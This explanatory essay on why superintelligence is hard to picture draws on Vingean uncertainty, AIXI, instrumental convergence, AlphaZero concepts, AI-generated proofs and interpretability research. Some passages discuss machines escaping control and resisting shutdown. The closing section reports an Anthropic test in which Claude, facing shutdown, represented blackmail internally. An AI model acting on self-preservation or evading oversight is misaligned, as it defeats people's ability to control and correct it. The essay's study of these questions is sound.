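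How much more a mind could learn from the same evidence matters most for flexibility, but it is harder to estimate. The history of science suggests that people often leave much of their evidence unused. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and they looked for an undiscovered planet to explain it. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915 without any new observation of Mercury. A quicker or better mind might have found the explanation decades earlier, although it would have needed other results too, including some from experiments that nobody had done in 1859. For some questions the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet, and a superintelligence would have to collect it as we do. Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure aging or restore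 the climate.

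## Why it is hard to picture a higher intelligence

Even people convinced that a mind could be more flexible than ours can't say how it would think. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem as a young science fiction writer. After publishing a story about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, he tried to write one about the first amplified human. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge reported that more and more science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

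An author can portray a mind faster than their own by spending a week on a clever reply and giving it to a character who answers in a second. Vinge thinks most speculation about superintelligence imagines this kind of mind, which Bostrom calls speed superintelligence. Vinge found it hard to say what a mind with better thoughts, not just faster ones, would be like.

A higher intelligence is hard to picture for several reasons. People can't predict the choices of a better thinker, they have no theory of what makes a mind general, they know only one species with human breadth, and they may lack some of the concepts a higher intelligence would use. Research could help with some of these problems much more than with others.

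### Predicting a stronger player

Chess shows why prediction fails. Players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score, on average,

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game.

If one player is rated 2800 and the other 2000, d is 800 and E is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player can expect about one point from every hundred games.

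Now suppose the weaker player could always predict what the stronger one would do in any position. The weaker player could then make the predicted move on every turn, so the two would be equally good and each could expect half a point per game. That contradicts the ratings, so a player who is 800 points weaker can't have this ability. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, applies the same argument to Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't play chess nearly as well as it did, so they can't have known in advance what moves it would make.

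The weaker player may still predict many of the stronger player's moves. If a piece is under attack and has only one safe square, almost anyone can see where it will go. But if the weaker player is right 90 percent of the time, the chance of predicting all 40 of the stronger player's moves in a game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. The four or so moves that the weaker player fails to predict are often the ones that decide the game.

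A spectator of the same ability could therefore be nearly certain who will win but have little idea how. Yudkowsky named this Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result.

The Arbital article uses a thought experiment to show that this confidence doesn't come from predicting the moves. At each turn, a person writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue. A move that seemed very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something good that the person missed. The person knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves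 in order to win, and a list of probabilities for each turn can't express that.

This reasoning has limits. Even a superintelligence would be predictable at tic-tac-toe, because people already know the best moves. In chess, everyone knows the program's goal, but when a machine's goal is unknown, we can infer from its intelligence only that it will probably succeed at something, not what that will be.

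People can also be very uncertain about what a machine might do in one domain but not in another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. We feel safe with such programs partly because we understand everything they can do outside the game. A superintelligence would exceed us in virtually all domains of interest, so there would be few where we understood everything it could do.

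Unpredictability is not a sign of intelligence either. Arbital adds in the same entry that a machine might surprise us because it looks for solutions where people seldom look, even if it is less competent than a person overall. The program that beat KataGo despite playing Go badly is a similar real example.

Research can't make a stronger mind fully predictable to a weaker one. Someone with a copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy, but then the copy works out the move, not the person. A machine that designed a better machine would face the same obstacle. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, it would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor would do. So even a superintelligence could not fully picture a mind much better than its own. Researchers might still learn more about what a machine is trying to do, including by examining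 its internal workings, and the spectator's confidence depends on that knowledge.

### No theory to extrapolate from

A good theory can describe things that nobody has built. The physics of heat, for example, sets a maximum efficiency for every possible heat engine. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or half, of the heat into work. An engineer can be sure of this without knowing what the engine will look like.

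Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of general intelligence, though they are confident that it is real and that machines could have more of it than we do. They can say informally that a more general mind can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they don't know how to quantify the environments or the challenges in them. They find this unsatisfying and wish people would understand general intelligence better before trying to build it.

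The formulas of Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Hernández-Orallo score a system's performance or its learning but don't explain what produces it. If someone doubled a person's working memory, we couldn't use any of the three formulas to predict which new subjects that person could learn.

AI developers have formulas for predicting how much a larger model's error will fall. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that doubling a language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, reduced its error at predicting text by about 5 percent, as long as it had enough data and training. Such scaling laws helped to persuade companies to build much larger models. But this error is an average over all kinds of text, so someone who knew that next year's model would have a 5 percent lower error could not work out whether it would be able to find a new proof or run a business.

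Research is most likely to reduce this obstacle. With a theory of generality, we might be able to work out how much more a mind could learn from the same evidence if it had ten times the memory, or we might find that returns diminish quickly above the human level. But such a theory may not exist. If the critics of a single scale are right, there might be many separate facts about particular abilities and no general law.

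Even a complete theory of intelligence would not give us a detailed picture of what a higher intelligence would do. Deep Blue's programmers knew exactly how it worked: it searched through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. They understood it far better than anyone understands a brain, but still couldn't predict its moves. A single equation completely defines AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, but nobody can tell from it what AIXI would do about cancer.

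### The village idiot and Einstein

Without a theory, people rely on examples. We have observed no other mind as broad as the human one, so our idea of "smarter" comes mostly from differences between people. A clever student finishes the exam early, remembers more and needs fewer explanations, and it is natural to imagine a superintelligence as the same student with even better marks.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that we misjudge how much room there is above human intelligence because we deal socially only with other people. He describes two diagrams. The first shows how intelligence looks in everyday life, as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The second line begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, followed by the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and continues far to the right.

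He puts them so close together because their brains have nearly the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments. Either brain differs much more from a chimpanzee's. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two men was Einstein.

When Yudkowsky showed the second diagram at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". One can defend Hofstadter's view by comparing what people can do instead of how their brains are built. Most people could not have contributed anything to general relativity, and in this respect the average person is closer to a chimpanzee than to Einstein. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess would probably be rated below 1,000. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and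 the best programs are rated about 3,600, though their ratings come mostly from games against other programs and so aren't strictly comparable. By this measure, the beginner is more than twice as far from Carlsen as Carlsen is from the best program.

Yudkowsky's diagram shows differences in design, while Hofstadter's objection is about differences in performance. The two don't have to match, and the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that they don't. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that ours is largely a bigger version of the same thing. If similar design meant similar intelligence, the chimpanzee would have to move much closer to us on the line. There is also no single correct line on which to place them.

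So the diagram doesn't establish that the human range is narrow. But the objection isn't very reassuring about machines. If minor adjustments to a brain can make the difference between someone who can't follow general relativity and someone who can invent it, then fairly small improvements to a machine as intelligent as a person might take it far past us.

The diagram also seems to imply that a machine would pass through the human range quickly, but the evidence for this is mixed. A chess program could beat some amateurs in tournament games by 1967, but no program beat the world champion for another 30 years. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, the best score rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect in well under a year, although part of the gain came from better harnesses.

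Yudkowsky fills the right side of his line with beings from science fiction, such as computers the size of planets. He acknowledges that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy, and writes that if you imagine what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking".

He noticed the same difficulty in his readers. If he had asked them to imagine a superintelligence in a box, looking at the world through a webcam, they would have wondered how it could interpret a flat picture. They would not have used even their own ingenuity to work out what someone could learn from a grid of changing dots. So he told a story about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins who think about the problem for decades. Readers could follow that, but only because he had replaced a better mind with many familiar ones and plenty of time.

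More examples would make a higher intelligence easier to picture, and research can supply some. Animals show other ways of organizing a mind, and chess programs show what superhuman play looks like in one narrow field. Grandmasters have changed their own play after studying those programs' games, so people can learn from a superhuman example once they have it. But nobody can study a machine with superhuman breadth without first building one, and if such a machine would be dangerous, building it is a bad way to learn what it is like.

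### Ideas that may not fit in a human mind

All of this assumes that people could understand a higher intelligence if they had the right theory and enough examples. The philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that minds can understand everything. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he says that a type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp it. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't, and a person can understand electrons, which a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason to think the series ends with a mind that can understand everything.

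Closure is a limit of the mind, and it doesn't make what the mind fails to understand any less real. Electrons exist even though monkeys can't conceive of them. A mind may also notice a problem that it can't solve. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why water boils or iron rusts. It might still realize that these things need an explanation, and it would then be permanently puzzled.

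McGinn believed that people are in this position with consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, but thought that we can't discover what it is. He argued, for example, that if we had a theory that fully explained how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, we would understand what those experiences are like. He thought that we can't understand this because we don't navigate by echoes, and concluded that we can't have the theory.

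Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn's arguments show only that some answers are hard for us to grasp psychologically, not that a true theory is out of reach. For example, physicists can write down quantum mechanics, test it and use it to design computer chips, although most would admit that it makes no intuitive sense. People might likewise have a correct theory of a superintelligence, and use it successfully, without ever feeling that they understood such a mind.

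McGinn's own history of the subject also shows the risk of declaring a problem beyond human understanding. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) considers a more extreme case than McGinn's puzzled mind, which at least knows what it is puzzled about. Wolpert points out that a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, can't even conceive of a question. Similarly, there may be things we can't even ask about because we can't form the necessary thoughts. Nobody can give an example, since describing one would require conceiving of it.

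The usual reply is that people have ways of extending their minds that a paramecium lacks, especially language, writing and mathematics. With a little arithmetic, people can learn facts about objects they can't picture, such as how many edges a four-dimensional cube has. A square has 4 corners, an ordinary cube has 8, and a four-dimensional cube has 16. In four dimensions, 4 edges meet at each corner. Multiplying 16 by 4 gives 64, but this counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are 32 edges.

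Wolpert regards language as perhaps the most important of these extensions, which he calls cognitive prostheses. But he considers it very limited, and since people ultimately express mathematics in language, he suspects mathematics is limited too. Prostheses may let us do more of what we could already do without giving us any new kind of ability. The four-dimensional cube partly fits this suspicion, because we reach it by continuing a pattern that starts with the square. If some part of reality has no connection to anything we can already think about, we would have no pattern to continue.

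Deutsch would deny that any part of reality is like this, but people probably can't settle the matter by themselves, because they see only the explanations they find. A superintelligence might provide evidence either way. If it kept giving correct answers that the best human experts could not understand after years of study, even with its help, that would be a good reason to believe in human closure. If the limit exists, teaching and better notation could delay our reaching it, but only changing our brains would remove it.

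### What ants would ask for

A gap in concepts between people and a superintelligence would matter when people tried to tell it what to do. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, can't give an example of an option that no human could dream of, because he is human. So he imagines that ants have somehow made people want whatever ants want, as ants understand it, and he writes short fictional memoirs by people who serve them. He assumes that these people are willing to obey, so the difficulty is finding an instruction that would turn out well.

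In the first memoir, people are good at building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters, which are jobs that ants can understand. But when the ants start dying of a disease, the people have no idea what to do because nothing in their instructions led them to study the world.

In the second memoir, people have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals next to the colonies and kill them there, sometimes too late. If a person misuses a reward like this, other people can at least see afterward what went wrong. But the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and they couldn't understand them even if someone explained.

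Stricter instructions prevent this but leave most of people's abilities unused. People who may only give the ants information can tell them where to find food but can't explain infection to them. If people may only take actions that ants would recognize, they can steer a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus killing the ant.

In the last memoir, people try to do what the ants would want if they understood everything that people understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want if they understood this much. An ant that could understand relativity would be so different from a real ant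 that we might learn nothing about real ants from its wishes. The Council could decide to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would be the Council's own idea of what is good for ants.

Something similar can happen between people. Many doctors once believed that bad air from rotting matter caused disease. Suppose a town from that time asked a modern doctor to protect it from bad air. Draining the swamps would help, because it removes the mosquitoes that spread malaria. But if cholera came, the doctor would have to treat the water, which has nothing to do with bad air. A good doctor would treat it anyway, because the townspeople obviously want to be healthy. The doctor could also explain germs to them in an afternoon, whereas Conitzer's ants couldn't understand an explanation.

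The comparison with ants may exaggerate our difficulties, because ants have no language in which to ask what a farm is, while people can ask questions, study for years and take advice. Conitzer considers that a machine might be smarter than us in every way without being far beyond us, so that people could still usefully take part in decisions after enough work. He finds this more plausible if language and culture can keep extending human understanding. But it requires that nothing important is permanently beyond us, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He takes quantum physics as some evidence to the contrary, since people still have little intuitive grasp of the theory after a century. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction suggests that this evidence is weak, because physicists who lack an intuitive grasp of the theory can still say what they want a quantum computer to do.

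Even a very limited mind can predict something about a much greater one. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's ideas on an email list, where the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict people quite well in the insects' own terms. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal that might be dangerous, and it is sometimes right. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among us for thousands of years. Finney concluded that we might predict some aspects of a superhuman mind's behavior even if we couldn't understand most of its thoughts. But the insects' predictions are limited, since a butterfly that flies away from an approaching hand can't foresee that someone will plow up the meadow.

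### Whether the missing picture is evidence

We would be unable to picture a superintelligence whether or not one could exist, so our inability to picture it is not evidence that it is impossible. People regularly build things that do what their builders could not have described. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play chess. He could not have described the games that later programs would play, but that was no evidence that such programs were impossible.

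Skeptics have a fair complaint about vagueness. In the same email debate, the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out what Vinge was predicting and concluded that he seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". If advocates answer every question by saying that the machine would be beyond our understanding, nobody can test their claims. Bostrom's definition avoids most of this problem because it refers to performance. People could check whether a machine outperformed them at science or strategy without knowing how it did so.

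Our inability to picture a superintelligence is not evidence that it would be hostile. In the chess example, the spectator's confidence depends on knowing what the player wants. If a machine reliably wanted to cure a disease without harming anyone, we could expect a good result without being able to predict its methods, much as a patient trusts a surgeon. Our uncertainty about its methods, called Vingean uncertainty, doesn't make it less likely to succeed than a machine that wanted something terrible.

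The difficulty of picturing a higher intelligence affects how much we can rely on safeguards. Suppose that engineers block every way they can think of for a machine to escape their control. If the machine is no more inventive than they are, that may be enough. If it is far more inventive, their failure to think of another way out is weak evidence that there isn't one, just as a chess player who can't see a threat from a much stronger opponent should not conclude that there is none. The same difficulty is a reason to doubt detailed stories of how a superintelligence would defeat us, since anyone who could predict its plan step by step would have to be about as good at planning as the machine.

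## What can be inferred about non-human intelligence

People who can't picture a higher intelligence may still be able to learn something about one indirectly. Scientists began to learn what the stars are made of by analyzing starlight, within thirty years of the philosopher Auguste Comte writing in 1835 that people would never find out. To learn about a higher intelligence, people can reason about the range of possible minds, a mathematically ideal agent, or what a machine would need to achieve almost any goal. They can also study machines that already surpass people in one field, and look inside machines that learned from human writing.

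### Maps of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers explore what he called the space of possible minds. As Yampolskiy (2014) explains in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman expected many sudden jumps between things without minds and things with them, rather than a single dividing line or a smooth scale. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and then explain the differences by how the systems work.

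*Conscious Exotica*, a 2016 essay by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, maps things by how human-like their behavior is and by their capacity for consciousness. A brick is near zero on both axes, and people are high on both. Shanahan was particularly interested in beings that might be richly conscious yet behave nothing like us. His map has no axis for intelligence, so it can't show where a superintelligence would be. But it does separate human-like behavior from consciousness, which people tend to conflate, and a machine could be very unlike us whether or not it was conscious.

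Yampolskiy treats every mind as a computer program and argues that there are infinitely many. If a mind's favorite number is 7, changing it to 8, then 9, and so on forever produces a different mind each time. So does adding a delay of one nanosecond after each step of a mind's thinking, then two nanoseconds, then three. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so human minds are a tiny part of the whole. He borrows a picture from Yudkowsky, in which a tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of a huge map contains every other possible mind.

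The argument is valid, but it shows very little. Two minds that differ only in their favorite number are alike in every way that matters, so an infinite number of minds need not include any that are very strange. We also can't infer from the size of the space which minds will exist. There are about 2 × 10^28 ways to arrange 20 letters, and nearly all are gibberish, yet almost any 20 letters in a book belong to real words, because people write books for readers. Similarly, engineers don't pick minds at random, but train them on human text, give them tasks people care about and sell them to human customers. The map of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that a machine must resemble us because it is intelligent, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a resemblance is.

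Yampolskiy also argues that people could never fully understand some minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some other minds have far more, so we could not represent them all. The argument holds for a complete description of such a mind, but people rarely need one. Nobody could track the more than 10^22 molecules in a liter of air, but a student can calculate how much its pressure will rise when it is heated.

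### The ideal agent

Hutter's AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, is an attempt to define the best possible mind instead of surveying all of them. AIXI starts by treating every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis about the world, and it gives more weight to those with shorter programs. When it observes something, it drops the hypotheses that predicted something else. (If a hypothesis gives only probabilities, AIXI raises or lowers its weight according to how well it predicted.) It then follows the plan π that maximizes

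Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

Here w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)) if μ fits everything AIXI has observed and 0 otherwise. K(μ) is again the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the plan π would earn from now on in μ. A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation.

Suppose a machine has a red button and a blue button, one of which pays out on each turn, and there are only three hypotheses: red always pays, blue always pays, or they take turns, starting with red. If the shortest programs for these take 3, 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 4 to 1. AIXI presses red first, because red pays under hypotheses with 5/9 of the weight. If red pays, "always blue" is ruled out and "always red" has 80 percent of the remaining weight, so AIXI presses red again. If red doesn't pay this time, only "they take turns"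 is left, and AIXI gets every payout from then on.

According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore. If trying something unfamiliar might lead to much more reward later, plans that include trying it already score higher. Once AIXI's uncertainty about its environment is low enough, it stops exploring.

A short proof shows how little evidence this kind of learner needs. Suppose it answers a series of yes-or-no questions about what will happen next, each time choosing the answer with more total weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, it drops the hypotheses that favored that answer, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true hypothesis always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). After more than K mistakes, the total would be smaller than the weight of the true hypothesis alone, which is impossible.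 So in a world with fixed rules that take 1,000 bits to describe, the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however many questions it answers.

No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to run every program to find out which ones fit the observations, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Because of the halting problem, it couldn't identify all of these in advance. Even if the search were limited to programs of at most 100 bits, each stopped after a fixed time, it would still mean running more than 10^30 programs before every decision. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that needed far less computation, and it learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified version of Pac-Man by trial and error. This was a real achievement for a single method, but it was far from general intelligence.

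We can therefore infer something from AIXI about the limits of learning, but very little about how a real system would work. Unlike AIXI, real systems have to take shortcuts, and those shortcuts determine what the systems are good and bad at.

AIXI also can't model itself. All its hypotheses are programs that a computer could run, and AIXI isn't such a program, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. A real machine has to account for the computer it runs on and other machines like itself. Genewein and colleagues mention recent work that extends the theory to such cases.

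Genewein and colleagues argue that a network that learns to predict an enormous variety of text has to find compact patterns in it, which makes it a rough version of AIXI's predictor that is practical to run. Adding a way to plan would approximate the rest of AIXI. This suggests that no theoretical barrier prevents today's methods from leading to superintelligence, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

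### What almost any goal requires

Some predictions about a machine depend on its goals and not on how it thinks. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent machines would try to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources, use them efficiently and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, and that very different goals would still lead to some of the same intermediate steps. This second claim is known as instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to breed roses both need electricity. Neither can work once switched off, and each would probably achieve less of its original goal if someone gave it a new one.

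A simple count appears to support the argument. Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one they favor most, so the chance that its goals favor staying on is 75 percent. If staying on leads to 99 other outcomes, the chance is 99 percent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems based on a similar idea in 2021.

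The count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the machine cares what happens to its roses after it is switched off, switching it off leads to many possible outcomes, some good and some bad. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He found no such tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

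The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) and related essays that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that a machine would seek it, much less disempower humanity. Similarly, money helps with most human goals, but very few people rob banks to get it.

People avoid robbing banks because they would probably get caught, most of them think it is wrong, and there are easier ways to earn money. A machine that was much more capable than the police and cared only about its task might have none of these reasons. So Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't settle the question. The answer also depends on what else the machine cares about and what it can get away with. Random desires are a poor guide to this, just as random minds were a poor guide to which minds people will build, because developers try to give their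 systems particular goals, though they may fail.

We can still predict that if a machine pursues an ambitious, open-ended goal over a long time, it will have some reason to avoid being switched off, and it will act on that reason unless something else outweighs it. This prediction is useful because it holds for machines of any design, but we can't infer from it how strong that reason will be.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

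AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, so it might well use ideas that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the activity inside its network along both lines. They then searched for a simple pattern in this activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the version published in the journal *PNAS*, describes this search as convex optimization, a standard mathematical method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. Each pattern was a candidate concept, such as a type of plan.

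Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They trained a weaker version of the network on examples of each concept to see whether it could be taught, which they judged by whether the network got better at new positions of the same type. They also checked whether the concept was new by comparing it with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from games between strong human players, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.

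Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions. The study was small and had no comparison group, so the players may have improved through practice alone. But it is direct evidence that a machine can use concepts the best human players don't know, and that people can learn them by studying examples.

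The researchers deliberately discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network, and those may include the strangest ones. The study is therefore not evidence that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm that a machine is right before they understand why. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the most famous case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 AI agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The agents exchanged millions of messages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently settled" but had not finished its formal evaluation.

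On October 6, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). A human referee who spent a month on each would need 60 years to check them all. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer system for verifying mathematics. A person or machine writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean's language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is about, so it works equally well on a proof that no human would have thought of.

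Lean can't check whether a theorem written in its language means what people think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero. This convention is convenient, but someone who forgets it could state a different theorem from the one they had in mind. So a person still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

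The manuscripts without Lean proofs deserve much less confidence, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. The collection includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. In *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), The Next Web reported that this proof did not follow the standard procedure. Until someone checks such a manuscript, it shows only that the model can write something that looks like a proof.

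Checking a proof before understanding it has a precedent. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians complained that the proof gave them no insight. We can infer only a limited amount about non-human intelligence from the new proofs, because people posed the problems and chose the rules of proof, and the model learned from human mathematics. When a model disproved a conjecture connected with a famous geometry problem of Paul Erdős earlier in 2026, outside mathematicians were able to check and analyze its argument. The new proofs are too recent for anyone to know whether some of them will still be baffling after years of study.

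### A shared workspace inside a language model

Researchers can also look for familiar ideas in a model's internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude does much of its deliberate reasoning with a small set of patterns that correspond to words. They compared this with the global workspace theory of the human brain. According to the theory, many specialized systems work separately and unconsciously, and we become aware of something when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can use.

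A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and the activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a slight change in these numbers would affect the words the model might produce, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts because a link found in one text might not hold in others. If strengthening a certain pattern in the numbers makes the model more likely to produce the word "spider" in most contexts, that pattern stands for "spider", even when the model doesn't produce the word.

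Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports tests of whether the model uses these patterns. In one test, researchers asked it to complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model was answering four questions about France. It then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. Since a single edit changed all four answers, the model must have been using one shared representation of the country.

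Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The workspace patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. With all of them removed, the model could still write fluently and find facts in a text, but its success at problems with several steps fell almost to zero.

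In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues assess the findings at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, call the result a landmark. They note that the model can hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items for people, but these seem to amount to only about six separate ideas. They add that the human workspace relies on self-sustaining loops of activity, which the model largely lacks, and that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the experiments on a different model, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

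Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns that correspond to single words, so their method would have missed an idea without a word. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the model thinks only in human concepts. However, they also found that removing these patterns destroyed the model's ability to reason in several steps, which the method did not guarantee. At least in this model, that kind of reasoning depends heavily on things it could put into words. Some of the patterns made no sense to the researchers. These might be noise, ideas that take more than one word to express, or real content that people fail to recognize.

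### Ideas with no human equivalent

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions, if any exist, that a model makes and uses but that no human concept adequately captures. A model's unfamiliar ideas needn't all be of this kind. A mermaid is unfamiliar, but anyone who knows what people and fish are can understand what one is.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are far more possible distinctions than people could describe. A network with only ten on/off units has 1,024 possible states, and there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, ways to sort these states into two groups. If the number of states is infinite, as mathematicians often assume for simplicity, most of the ways to sort them have no finite description. But ten light switches have as many possible distinctions as the ten-unit network, so a large number of them isn't evidence of thoughts beyond our understanding.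 Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses. We can't infer what training produces by counting possibilities, which is also a problem for Yampolskiy's infinity of minds.

Pierucci and colleagues' better argument is about how researchers search for concepts in models. Most methods start from a human concept, such as lying or refusing a request, and look for something inside the model that corresponds to it, so it is unsurprising that researchers keep finding human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model instead. To be a candidate for a non-human concept, a pattern would have to be one that researchers can find reliably in many contexts, and altering it would have to change the model's behavior. Attempts to say what it means would also have to fail or keep giving different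 answers.

The examples are hypothetical. One is a feature in a model that responds to a false promise, to a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, and to a line of code that changes a program's result at the last moment. The word "surprise" roughly covers all three, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

Even if researchers found a pattern that met all the conditions, they might just not have worked out its meaning yet. AlphaZero's chess concepts had no human names either, until people studied them. To show that humans could never grasp a concept, researchers would have to rule out every way of explaining it, which is probably impossible. The proposal is therefore better for finding unfamiliar ideas than for proving that any of them are beyond human understanding. Knowing that a pattern leads to dangerous behavior can still be useful for safety, even if nobody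 can say what the pattern means.

### How alien language models are

The evidence so far suggests that models trained on human text are less alien than the maps of possible minds would lead us to expect. They learn human languages and categories, and use those categories to reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Patterns for "blackmail", "threat" and "fake" appeared in the model before it had written a word. A person reading the same emails might well have had the same thoughts, including the suspicion that the situation was staged.

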